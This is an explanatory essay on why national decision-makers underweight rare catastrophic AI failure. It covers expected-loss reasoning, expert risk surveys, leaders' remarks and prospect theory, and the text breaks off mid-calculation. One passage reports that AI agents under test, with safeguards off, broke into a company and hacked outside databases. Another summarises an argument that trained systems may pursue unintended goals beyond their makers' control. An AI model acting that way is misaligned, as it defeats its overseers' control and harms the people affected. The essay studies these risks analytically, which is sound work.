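# Why national decision-makers underweight low-probability AI failure

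## What does it mean to underweight a rare AI failure?

Underweighting a risk means giving it less influence on a decision than its probability and harm warrant. The most important decisions about risks from advanced artificial intelligence belong to national decision-makers: heads of government and ministers, legislators who vote on budgets and laws, senior security officials, and the officials who run individual AI programmes. A programme head can delay a deployment, and a finance minister can refuse to fund a testing laboratory. A head of government can overrule both but usually has less time for the subject than either.

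AI failure means an advanced AI system acting against its operators' intentions with catastrophic results. It includes loss of control, where nobody can stop or correct the system. The term excludes catastrophes in which the system does what its operators want, such as when an army uses it to commit an atrocity.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and operators intend. It takes money, computing power and time. The private value of alignment is the benefit that a state expects for itself from making its own AI safer. Because a catastrophic failure could also harm other countries, this private value can be much smaller than the value to the world. A race, in which each state expects a large advantage from obtaining advanced AI before its rival, can lower it further.

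### Expected loss

Nobody can call a weight too small without a standard to measure it against. The usual standard is expected loss, the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do, or p × L. Take a programme with a 2% chance, over its lifetime, of a failure that would cost 500 units, where a unit might be a billion dollars or a thousand lives. The expected loss is 0.02 × 500 = 10 units. No one will ever lose exactly 10: the programme will cost the world 500 units or nothing, and 10 is the average over many such programmes. (The 2% is only an illustration; specialists dispute the real figure.)

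Richard Posner, a United States appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, applied the same arithmetic to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). If a wave of that size kills 250,000 people once a century, he reasoned, it kills an average of 2,500 a year, and a government should compare the annual cost of protection with that figure.

How much a leader should spend on a measure depends on how far it would reduce the expected loss, not just on how large that loss is. Suppose extra testing would cut the chance of failure from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from 10 units to 5, so the testing is worth buying at any price below 5. If no test could lower the 2%, the leader should spend nothing on tests, however alarming the risk. Posner gives a similar case in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008):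 if spending $1 billion on precautions cuts an expected cost of $10 billion to $500 million, spending a second billion to remove the remaining $500 million would be a bad investment.

Expected loss also treats a 2% chance of losing 500 units as equal to a certain loss of 10. Many people would think the gamble worse, because a state may not recover from losing 500. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, allows for this in his 2005 review of Posner's work in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. He adds a premium for risk aversion, and on that view expected loss is the minimum weight to give the risk.

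### Belief, weight and incentive

Suppose the testing costs 3 units and is worth 5 by the figures above, but a leader turns it down. Several quite different kinds of leader might do this.

One decision-maker underweights the failure because he misjudges its probability. He believes it is 0.2%, although the evidence supports 2%. Halving a 0.2% risk of losing 500 units saves only half a unit on average, so 3 units seems to him far too much to pay for it.

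Another decision-maker accepts the 2% and would repeat it correctly at a hearing, but when she chooses, she gives it no more weight than 0.2% should get. The influence a stated probability has on a choice is called its decision weight, and hers is a tenth of what it should be. She too acts as if the testing were worth half a unit.

A third leader accepts the 2% and weighs it properly, but only a tenth of the harm would fall on his own country. He counts a loss of 50 units where the world would lose 500, so alignment work that takes one percentage point off the risk is again worth only half a unit to him, and it costs 3. His facts and arithmetic are right, and the fault lies in his incentives. The same calculation applies to a politician who considers the damage to his career instead of the damage to his country.

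One expression covers all of them. If a leader believes that a measure would lower the probability from b₀ to b₁, gives a probability b the decision weight w(b), and bears a share s of the loss L, the measure is worth

s × [w(b₀) − w(b₁)] × L

to that leader. With accurate beliefs, weights equal to the probabilities and the whole loss to answer for, the expression gives the full 5 units.

| Leader | Believed risk, before and after testing | Weight given to it | Share of loss borne | Worth of testing | What could change the decision |
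|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2% → 1% | 2% → 1% | all | 5 | nothing needed |
| Fault of belief | 0.2% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.1% | all | 0.5 | better evidence |
| Fault of weight | 2% → 1% | 0.2% → 0.1% | all | 0.5 | a different way of presenting or taking the decision |
| Fault of incentive | 2% → 1% | 2% → 1% | one tenth | 0.5 | a larger share of the loss |

The three leaders' refusals look the same from outside, but they come from different faults, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Test results and independent assessments may persuade the leader who puts the risk at 0.2%, but the other two would learn nothing new from them.

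When decision-makers give a known probability too little weight, how it is presented may matter more than how accurate it is. Posner, in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, suggests adding up a risk over a longer period. An asteroid strike with an annual probability of 1 in 75 million has a probability of roughly 1 in 750,000 over a century, which may be high enough to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could also commit in advance to act once the probability reaches an agreed level, so that action wouldn't depend on how alarming officials find the number at the time.

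Neither device helps when the decision-maker will not bear the loss. The remedy then is to make them bear it or to take the decision away from them. Lipsitch and colleagues (2016) treat people's poor protection against unpredictable dangers as a market failure, and propose regulation and compulsory liability insurance. A government can impose these on a company, but no one can impose them on a government, so the remaining option for governments is agreements between states.

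If the leader who bears a tenth of the loss also paid only a tenth of the bill for testing, he would buy it, because he would pay 0.3 for something worth 0.5 to him. He declines because his share of the cost is larger than his share of the loss. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, describe this mismatch for extreme risks in general, including artificial intelligence, where the costs of acting are immediate and national while the benefits go to everyone in the world and to later generations.

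The faults are harder to tell apart in practice than in a table. Lipsitch and colleagues describe rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks "as if" they were less probable than they are, which an official can do without believing the lower probability. An official with nothing to gain from precaution has a reason to give a low estimate in public, so that estimate is weak evidence of what the official believes.

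The faults also multiply. Suppose a leader estimates the probability of failure at half its true value, gives that estimate half the weight it deserves, and bears half the loss. None of these is a gross error, but together they reduce the value to her of the testing from 5 units to 0.625. Correcting any one fault would raise that to 1.25, and correcting any two would raise it to 2.5, still less than the price of 3. A reform could therefore work as intended and leave the decision unchanged.

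Inattention differs from all of these because the leader never considered the question and so has no belief, weight or share to correct. Posner thinks inattention is common. He argues that central governments face so many possible dangers that officials set a high threshold for attention and ignore whatever falls below it.

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, heard much the same in interviews with 16 people who had roles in the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants in the British government, the United States Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Another described persuading a congressional staff member to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research, although the member of Congress neither cared about the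 issue nor understood it. This is roughly what one would expect if inattention were the obstacle, since raising the matter could then be enough to change policy without changing the politician's estimate of the danger.

The interviewees named short-term incentives, crowded agendas and competition between states as obstacles, and hardly mentioned errors of individual judgement. This is only weak evidence for incentives and inattention over the other causes, because the sample was small, the researchers found people partly through trusted contacts, and few officials would volunteer that they misjudge probabilities. Nathan and Hyams point to climate policy, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science and still do not act decisively. Better evidence alone would not be enough to change that, but the example doesn't show whether decision-makers give the risk too little weight or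 lack the incentive to act on it.

### Posner and Wiener on the neglect of catastrophe

The general complaint predates the current concern with AI. Its best-known statement is Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book about asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) finds that Posner argues persuasively that all four get too little thought and effort, partly because psychological, cultural and social factors make it hard to think clearly about them. Posner also discusses superintelligent machines, but he set them aside as a danger that would need decades of scientific advance to become real.

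Posner's 2008 chapter applies the argument to the lack of tsunami precautions. Politicians serve limited terms. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has just under a 10% chance of happening within a decade and just under a 4% chance within a four-year term, so a politician who does nothing will probably have left office before it happens. Posner also cites the attention threshold. Where a danger crosses borders, smaller and poorer countries may wait for larger ones to pay, and the larger ones may hold back so as not to reward them for waiting. Posner adds that poor countries often have weak or corrupt governments, and that even well-governed poor countries spend less per head on safety.

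Elsewhere he blames ordinary procrastination. The magazine *Maclean's* reports in *Getting around to disaster prevention* that he thinks it gets worse when the damage looks repairable, when those responsible have short horizons, and when no one can attach an objective probability to the risk. Most of these conditions concern incentives and inattention, and even a clear-headed minister could delay for nearly any of these reasons.

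Posner also proposed a way to detect neglect from the outside, which he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis. Dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause gives the approximate probability implied by that spending. For example, spending $1 billion to prevent a $100 billion loss implies a probability of 1%. If independent estimates of the probability are far higher, the government may be spending too little.

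Parson worked out when this shortcut holds. Let E be the spending, and suppose that each extra 1% of spending lowers the probability P by α per cent. The spending that minimises the total of E and the expected loss P × L is then

E = α × P × L

and E divided by L gives P only when α is exactly 1. Where precautions work poorly, and α is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss that remains. A critic using Posner's shortcut would conclude that this faultless government believed in a probability ten times too low.

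The test can therefore show underweighting only when the gap between the probability implied by spending and the estimated probability is very wide, as it was for asteroids. In the early 2000s the United States spent about $4 million a year on assessing and avoiding the danger. Parson reports Posner's calculation that this spending implied an annual probability of about 1 in 800 million for a two-kilometre asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people, while the estimate from the scientific record was 1 in 250,000. No plausible disagreement about α could explain a gap that large, and Parson accepts that governments should do more.

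Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island in 2000, some people feared that its collisions might create a form of matter able to convert the whole Earth. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the risk, and they judged it slight without multiplying the probability by the loss. Posner did that calculation. He guessed a probability of 1 in 10 million a year and valued human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. The expected loss came to $60 million a year, enough to make the project's costs exceed its benefits. Parson shows that a different probability estimate would reverse this result. Over the collider's ten-year life, the expected loss has a present value of about $500 million using Posner's guess, but $10 million using an upper bound of 1 in 500 million a year from a team at the European laboratory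 CERN. Parson doubts that such a calculation could settle the matter, and expects the real disagreement to be over values, between prudence and the bold pursuit of knowledge and power.

Advanced AI is more like the collider than the asteroid because it has no long record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. This makes it harder to prove that a national leader is underweighting the risk.

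Decision-makers may be right to refuse even a measure that plainly passes the test. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. Wiener's review of Posner adds that people can imagine more disasters as they consider smaller probabilities, and that a precaution against one disaster may make another more likely.

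Wiener nonetheless shares the worry, which he calls the "tragedy of the uncommons", a term already included in the review. The phrase plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared forest or fishery because each gains by taking more. As a forest shrinks, timber grows scarce and prices rise, so institutions often adapt in time. A rare catastrophe may come without such warning and leave little chance to respond.

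In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) gives three reasons for this neglect. First, people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall a case, and no one can recall a disaster that has never happened. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. Second, through mass numbing, people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, which shrinks L in a leader's mind just as a low decision weight shrinks p. Third, the law underdeters, because the threat of a later penalty means little if the disaster would leave no one able to pay or collect it.

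Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty about the odds. He also suggests that experts are more alarmed than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public is often more alarmed about dangers people have lived through. If he is right, a leader who takes cues from voters will hear less about AI failure than one who listens to specialists, and will have less reason to spend anything on preventing it.

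## Is the risk small, and do leaders give it too little weight?

Wiener suggested that specialists worry more than the public about unprecedented disasters, and the newest forecasts about AI fit that suggestion. But specialists' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is sometimes differ by a factor of a hundred. Without at least a rough probability, nobody can say whether a leader who spends little on preventing AI failure is neglecting the danger or judging it correctly.

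### The newest estimates

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. It asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered one of three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

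The question includes outcomes that aren't AI failures, such as a dictator using an obedient system to disempower everyone else. It also leaves out catastrophic failures that wouldn't threaten the species, such as one that killed ten million people.

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The replies date from December 2024, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less in such journals and conferences.

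The response rate was low, so worried people may be overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which predates the new results, says the invitations did not mention risk. In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed campaigners cannot explain that figure. AI Impacts has not shown that the same is true of the rise to 10%.

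Medians also hide how much the researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that in one large survey that used this question, answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The paper's own experiment put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their answers are not independent evidence, because the models probably learned from the published surveys in training. An official who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may just get the researchers' figure again.

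In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts about a different outcome, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within any five-year span. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1% and 10%. A leader who thought these two scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would put the risk at 6% by 2100. People may therefore disagree about the danger largely because they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

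The same panel estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave it 70%, and the general public gave it 35%. Wiener would expect the public's estimate to be lower than those of the other two groups.

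A third group of specialists seems far more alarmed about the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk and, assuming business as usual, gave 18 of them a chance above 10% of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

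These figures are hard to reconcile with the institute's. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be above 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers that chance, but the institute's panel was asked about a lower threshold and gave only a one-in-four chance that an event of that size would come by 2031, even assuming that one does occur. The Delphi list also includes weapons, inequality and the concentration of power, and most of these harms can happen without an AI system disobeying anyone, so the list is better evidence that experts expect serious trouble from AI than that they expect AI failure.

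Superforecasters have been much less worried than AI experts about extinction from AI. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Those figures are now old, but they show how much two well-informed groups can disagree on the same question.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median | Spread |
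|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Portfolio.hu) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | 10% | 26% of them gave 25% or more |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid | not given |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
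| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | middle half from near zero to 1% |

### Why some think the risk is not low

Several people who work on AI put the danger well above these medians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50%, though the statement cited has no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

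These individuals chose to speak, so their views are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Williams's estimate is also conditional on governments doing nothing, and he could consistently give a much lower one for a world in which they acted.

The most uncompromising argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarizes it. They argue that nothing stops AI from advancing beyond human ability. Because developers train a neural network instead of designing it part by part, engineers cannot inspect its plans. The goals developers specify in training may not be the ones that guide the system's behavior once it can rewrite itself. If so, a system more capable than humans could pursue something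 its makers never intended, and they would be unable to stop it.

Anyone who accepts every step of the argument will think the outcome is close to certain if a developer builds such a system with present methods. The same facts can lead to a far lower probability if a person doubts even one step, for example because they expect engineers to learn to read a network's plans in time. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it.

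If these people are right, leaders are neglecting a large risk, and people's trouble with tiny probabilities explains much less of that neglect. Few ministers would struggle to understand a one-in-two chance of disaster. It would be more likely that they don't believe the risk is that high, or that they have an incentive to ignore it.

### Can such numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, think governments should set these probabilities aside. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), they consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

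One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers can do this for a driver because they have records of thousands of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither comparison helps much in judging whether people can build superintelligent machines or keep control of them.

Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they know how impact frequency falls with size and can extrapolate from many small strikes to a rare large one. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and political response. The same difference between the asteroid and the particle collider complicated Posner's calculations.

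That leaves judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past success at predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring can't detect exaggeration of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster came out ahead on one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion on another.

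They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose a number at the upper end of the plausible range. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

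The surveys support part of this complaint. In AI Impacts' latest round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The definitions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap. In earlier rounds, the extinction question limited to humans losing control of AI had a higher median answer than the general version, although a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it.

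None of this shows that the risk is small, because the lack of records and theory undermines an estimate of 0.1% as much as one of 10%. The suspicion of exaggeration is reasonable but hard to test because, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say, exaggeration of very small risks is almost impossible to detect. AI Impacts' comparison with respondents who had barely considered the subject answers the charge that campaigners inflated its 2023 median, but not the broader charge about AI researchers, who may believe in the power of their technology without ever having thought about extinction.

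Their political objection, separate from the statistical one, is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could accept, particularly when the restriction burdens some more than others. A ban on openly releasing AI models, for example, would burden companies and researchers who benefit from open models. An expert panel's guess of 10% is a weak justification for such a ban, even if the guess turns out to be good.

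A 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who have spent their careers disputing predictions of environmental catastrophe, disputes the AI scenarios more than the probability estimates. They accept that AI brings real risks, chiefly from misuse, but see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. In their account, every prominent incident involved models in training or in tests meant to push them to their limits. During the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when AI agents under test broke into a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products.

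The essay also criticises the focus on extinction. Its example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that ruled out extinction through nuclear war on the grounds that there are too few usable warheads, though such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. But the study found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The essayists ask why a system able to take over that much industry couldn't make more warheads.

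They are right that extinction is the wrong threshold for policy, and a government that accepted this would have more catastrophes to prevent. Their point about test conditions is weaker. The agents hacked outside databases, so the developers had failed to contain a system they knew they were testing without its usual safeguards. This is evidence about how developers handle their most capable systems, where a serious loss of control might begin.

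The essay goes on to call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the word both to a model that follows an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. This ambiguity doesn't affect the term "AI failure", which excludes the model that follows the order. Governments also need to prevent that kind of misuse, but by partly different means.

### Refusing to estimate

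AI Impacts concedes that its respondents' answers are rough guesses, but argues that governments have to guess anyway. Whether they speed up a technology or regulate it carefully, they are betting on the size of its benefits and harms. Many informed guesses may be better than the unstated guess of the official who has to decide.

The earlier example of testing shows how this works. A failure would cost 500 units, the testing would halve its probability, and the price is 3 units. If the probability is p, the testing saves

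½ × p × 500 = 250p

units on average, which is more than 3 whenever p is above 1.2%. A leader who declines the testing because no one can know p has still acted as if p were below 1.2%, unless something else about the testing counts against it. If the leader buys it, the implied p is above 1.2%.

The leader only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 1.2%, which is easier than estimating it exactly, but informed people can disagree even about that. Suppose the figures from the 2022 tournament applied to this programme. At the AI experts' 3%, the testing would be worth 7.5 units, so the leader should buy it. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would be worth 0.95 units, so the leader should not. If the testing cost only half a unit, both estimates would justify buying it, and the disagreement over the probability would not affect the decision.

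Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against burdensome restrictions that only a high risk estimate could justify than against a modest precaution that is worthwhile across most of the range of estimates.

### What leaders have said

Donald Trump has spoken about the risk more bluntly than most heads of government. On 10 September 2026, a reporter asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, and he replied, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He worried that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win at AI, and he put its lead over China at about a year.

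That month Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Over the loudspeaker, Trump told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* reports that he accused AI's critics of playing into the hands of people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China.

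By November Trump's tone had softened. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said that the risks could be managed and that he didn't mind guardrails (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He still opposed any rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also claimed that China had no guardrails, although China has had binding rules on generative AI services since 2023.

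The change was smaller than it looked. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had already reported on 13 September that Trump was not against some guardrails. But his account of the danger did change. "Hoax" implies a probability near zero, which would give a leader no reason to pay for any protection. Calling the danger "manageable" implies that it exists and can be reduced. As the testing example shows, a reducible risk is the kind most worth spending money on, so calling AI failure manageable does not justify doing nothing about it.

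In both months Trump compared the risk with the danger of falling behind China. Pentagon officials similarly treated moving too slowly as worse than imperfect alignment in a January 2026 memo.

The European Commission called for global rules on AI in the same week as Trump's remarks in Dallas, shortly before he was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had gone further in September 2023, when she repeated to the European Parliament a statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The EU has fewer leading AI companies than the United States and would lose less by slowing them, so its greater concern need not come from a higher estimate of the probability of extinction.

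Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, came closest to reasoning in terms of expected loss. In a speech in October 2023 he described losing control of AI as an extreme and unlikely case that people should not lose sleep over, but argued that governments should prepare for it anyway because the consequences would be so serious. The following month Britain, the EU, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not.

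At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that a driver who isn't sure of the brakes can't confidently step on the accelerator. Trump tends to describe safeguards as something that could make his country lose the AI race, whereas Ding presented them as a condition of going fast. But Ding wasn't proposing to go slowly, and his remark doesn't show how much speed China would give up for more safety.

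### More urgent needs

A government could believe the 10% median estimate of AI failure and still spend its money elsewhere without underweighting the risk. In a country with no advanced AI developer, an unreliable electricity supply and too few clinics, testing foreign models might do almost nothing to lower the global risk, while the same money would certainly save lives in a clinic. The country might also want more AI to help its few doctors see more patients, and might have reason to resent rules that made AI expensive.

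In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio.hu, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The samples and methods differ, but this finding does not contradict AI Impacts' figures, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

Competing needs explain the behavior of poor countries better than that of the states building advanced AI. The United States can afford both clinics and laboratories, and its decisions have far more influence over whether a failure happens. Other needs better explain why its leaders would overlook the risk than why they would consider it and decline to act.

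### Underweighting or reasoned disagreement?

A leader can reject the alarming estimates and remain within the range of informed opinion. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical work through their differences. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. This gap of roughly 20 percentage points was expected to narrow by only about one. Yet the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. The sceptics had thought hard about the danger but expected it to take longer.

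If the probability is the sceptics' 0.12%, the testing in the example would be worth 0.3 units. A leader who refuses to pay 3 units for it may simply agree with them. Refusing to pay 0.1 would be harder to defend, because that makes sense only if the probability is below 0.04%, a third of the sceptics' figure. Refusing a cheap precaution is therefore stronger evidence that a leader gives the risk too little weight than refusing an expensive one. If a measure costs almost nothing and would not delay anything, neither a low estimate of the risk nor the race can easily explain a leader's refusal.

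The race does explain many refusals of burdensome measures. Suppose the testing takes long enough to raise the chance of losing to a rival by 10 percentage points, and losing would do the country 100 units of harm. The delay then adds 10 units of expected harm, twice what the testing prevents at a 2% risk. A leader with accurate beliefs and no bias would decline the testing.

But the 10 percentage points and the 100 units are guesses too. No state has ever won or lost a race to superintelligence, so there are no past cases for estimating the harm of losing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to that estimate as much as to the probability of AI failure. If a leader dismisses AI failure as speculation but treats the harm of defeat by China as known, that double standard is better evidence of underweighting than a low estimate of the risk would be. A leader is more likely to be disagreeing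 in good faith if he doubts both and can say what would change his mind about either.

Public remarks rarely show which of these a leader is doing. If a president said AI failure was likely, he would strengthen the case for a slowdown he opposes and might alarm investors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleges that AI executives reassure the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account of companies, but politicians have similar reasons to be guarded. Trump's change of tone in November came just after the Democrats won the midterm elections, and he said he was open to working with them on safeguards, but his private view of the danger may not have changed. Budgets and private advice would be better evidence, particularly a record of how likely officials thought failure was when they rejected a precaution.

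## Why do people ignore some small risks and exaggerate others?

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risk, implies that people who read a small probability usually give it too much weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979. It would help explain why the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy that costs more than it pays out on average. A minister who accepted a 2% estimate of AI failure and chose in this way would spend too much on preventing it, rather than refuse to pay for testing.

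Many people who live on flood plains decline to insure their houses. Whether someone exaggerates a small risk or ignores it depends partly on how they learned about it and partly on how frightening it is to imagine.

### The weight of a 1% chance

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured decision weights with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 1% chance of losing $400, and a list of certain losses. The student chose between the gamble and each certain loss, and the point where the choice switched showed which certain loss seemed as bad as the gamble. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss is only $4. A 1% chance of losing $200 seemed as bad as a certain loss of $3, although the expected loss is $2. The students received a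 flat fee, so none of these losses was real.

Tversky and Kahneman then fitted a curve to the choices. For a loss with probability p, the decision weight is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If δ were 1, every weight would equal its probability. Their median estimate for losses was 0.69. With p = 0.01, p^δ is about 0.0417 and (1 − p)^δ is about 0.9931, so

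w(0.01) ≈ 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^1.449 ≈ 0.040

A 1% chance therefore gets a weight of about 4%. Larger probabilities get too little weight, and a 50% chance counts as about 45%.

In the earlier example, testing cuts the chance of a 500-unit loss from 2% to 1%, which makes it worth 5 units. On the curve, 2% has a weight of about 6.2% and 1% has a weight of about 4.0%, so a leader with these weights would value the testing at roughly (0.062 − 0.040) × 500 = 11 units. Tversky and Kahneman also found that a loss twice as large feels slightly less than twice as bad. Allowing for this lowers the leader's valuation to about 9 units, still far more than the testing is worth.

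The curve is steepest next to zero, so people value eliminating a risk more than an equal reduction that leaves some of it in place. By the simpler calculation, the same leader would value cutting the chance from 1% to zero at about 20 units and cutting it from 2% to 1% at 11, although each cut reduces the expected loss by 5. Nobody can promise that testing will reduce the chance of AI failure to zero, so testing may lose out to projects whose backers promise to eliminate some other danger.

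Tversky and Kahneman found that the curve fitted well between 5% and 95%, but warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. This matters for AI because many estimates of catastrophe, including the sceptics' 0.12% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, are well below 5%. The formula would give a probability of 1 in 10,000 a weight 17 times as large, but their experiment gives no reason to trust it for probabilities that small.

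### Learning from events

The students in that experiment read the exact odds. Psychologists call a choice made this way a decision from description. In a decision from experience, a person learns the odds by seeing what happens, and the bias can reverse.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) divided 100 students at the Technion in Haifa into two groups. One group read the odds. The other saw two buttons on a screen, and each press drew an outcome from a hidden set. These students could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

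One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (an expected loss of 3.2). Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Only 25 students in each group faced this problem, and 32 points were worth just 64 cents, but the results followed the same pattern in all six problems.

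The typical student stopped after about 15 draws. In a sample that small, a rare outcome usually turns up less often than its probability suggests, and this happened to 78% of the students. All 12 who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also had more influence, and a rare event is unlikely to be among them. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

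Officials sample years instead of buttons. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it does not happen in 20 years is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

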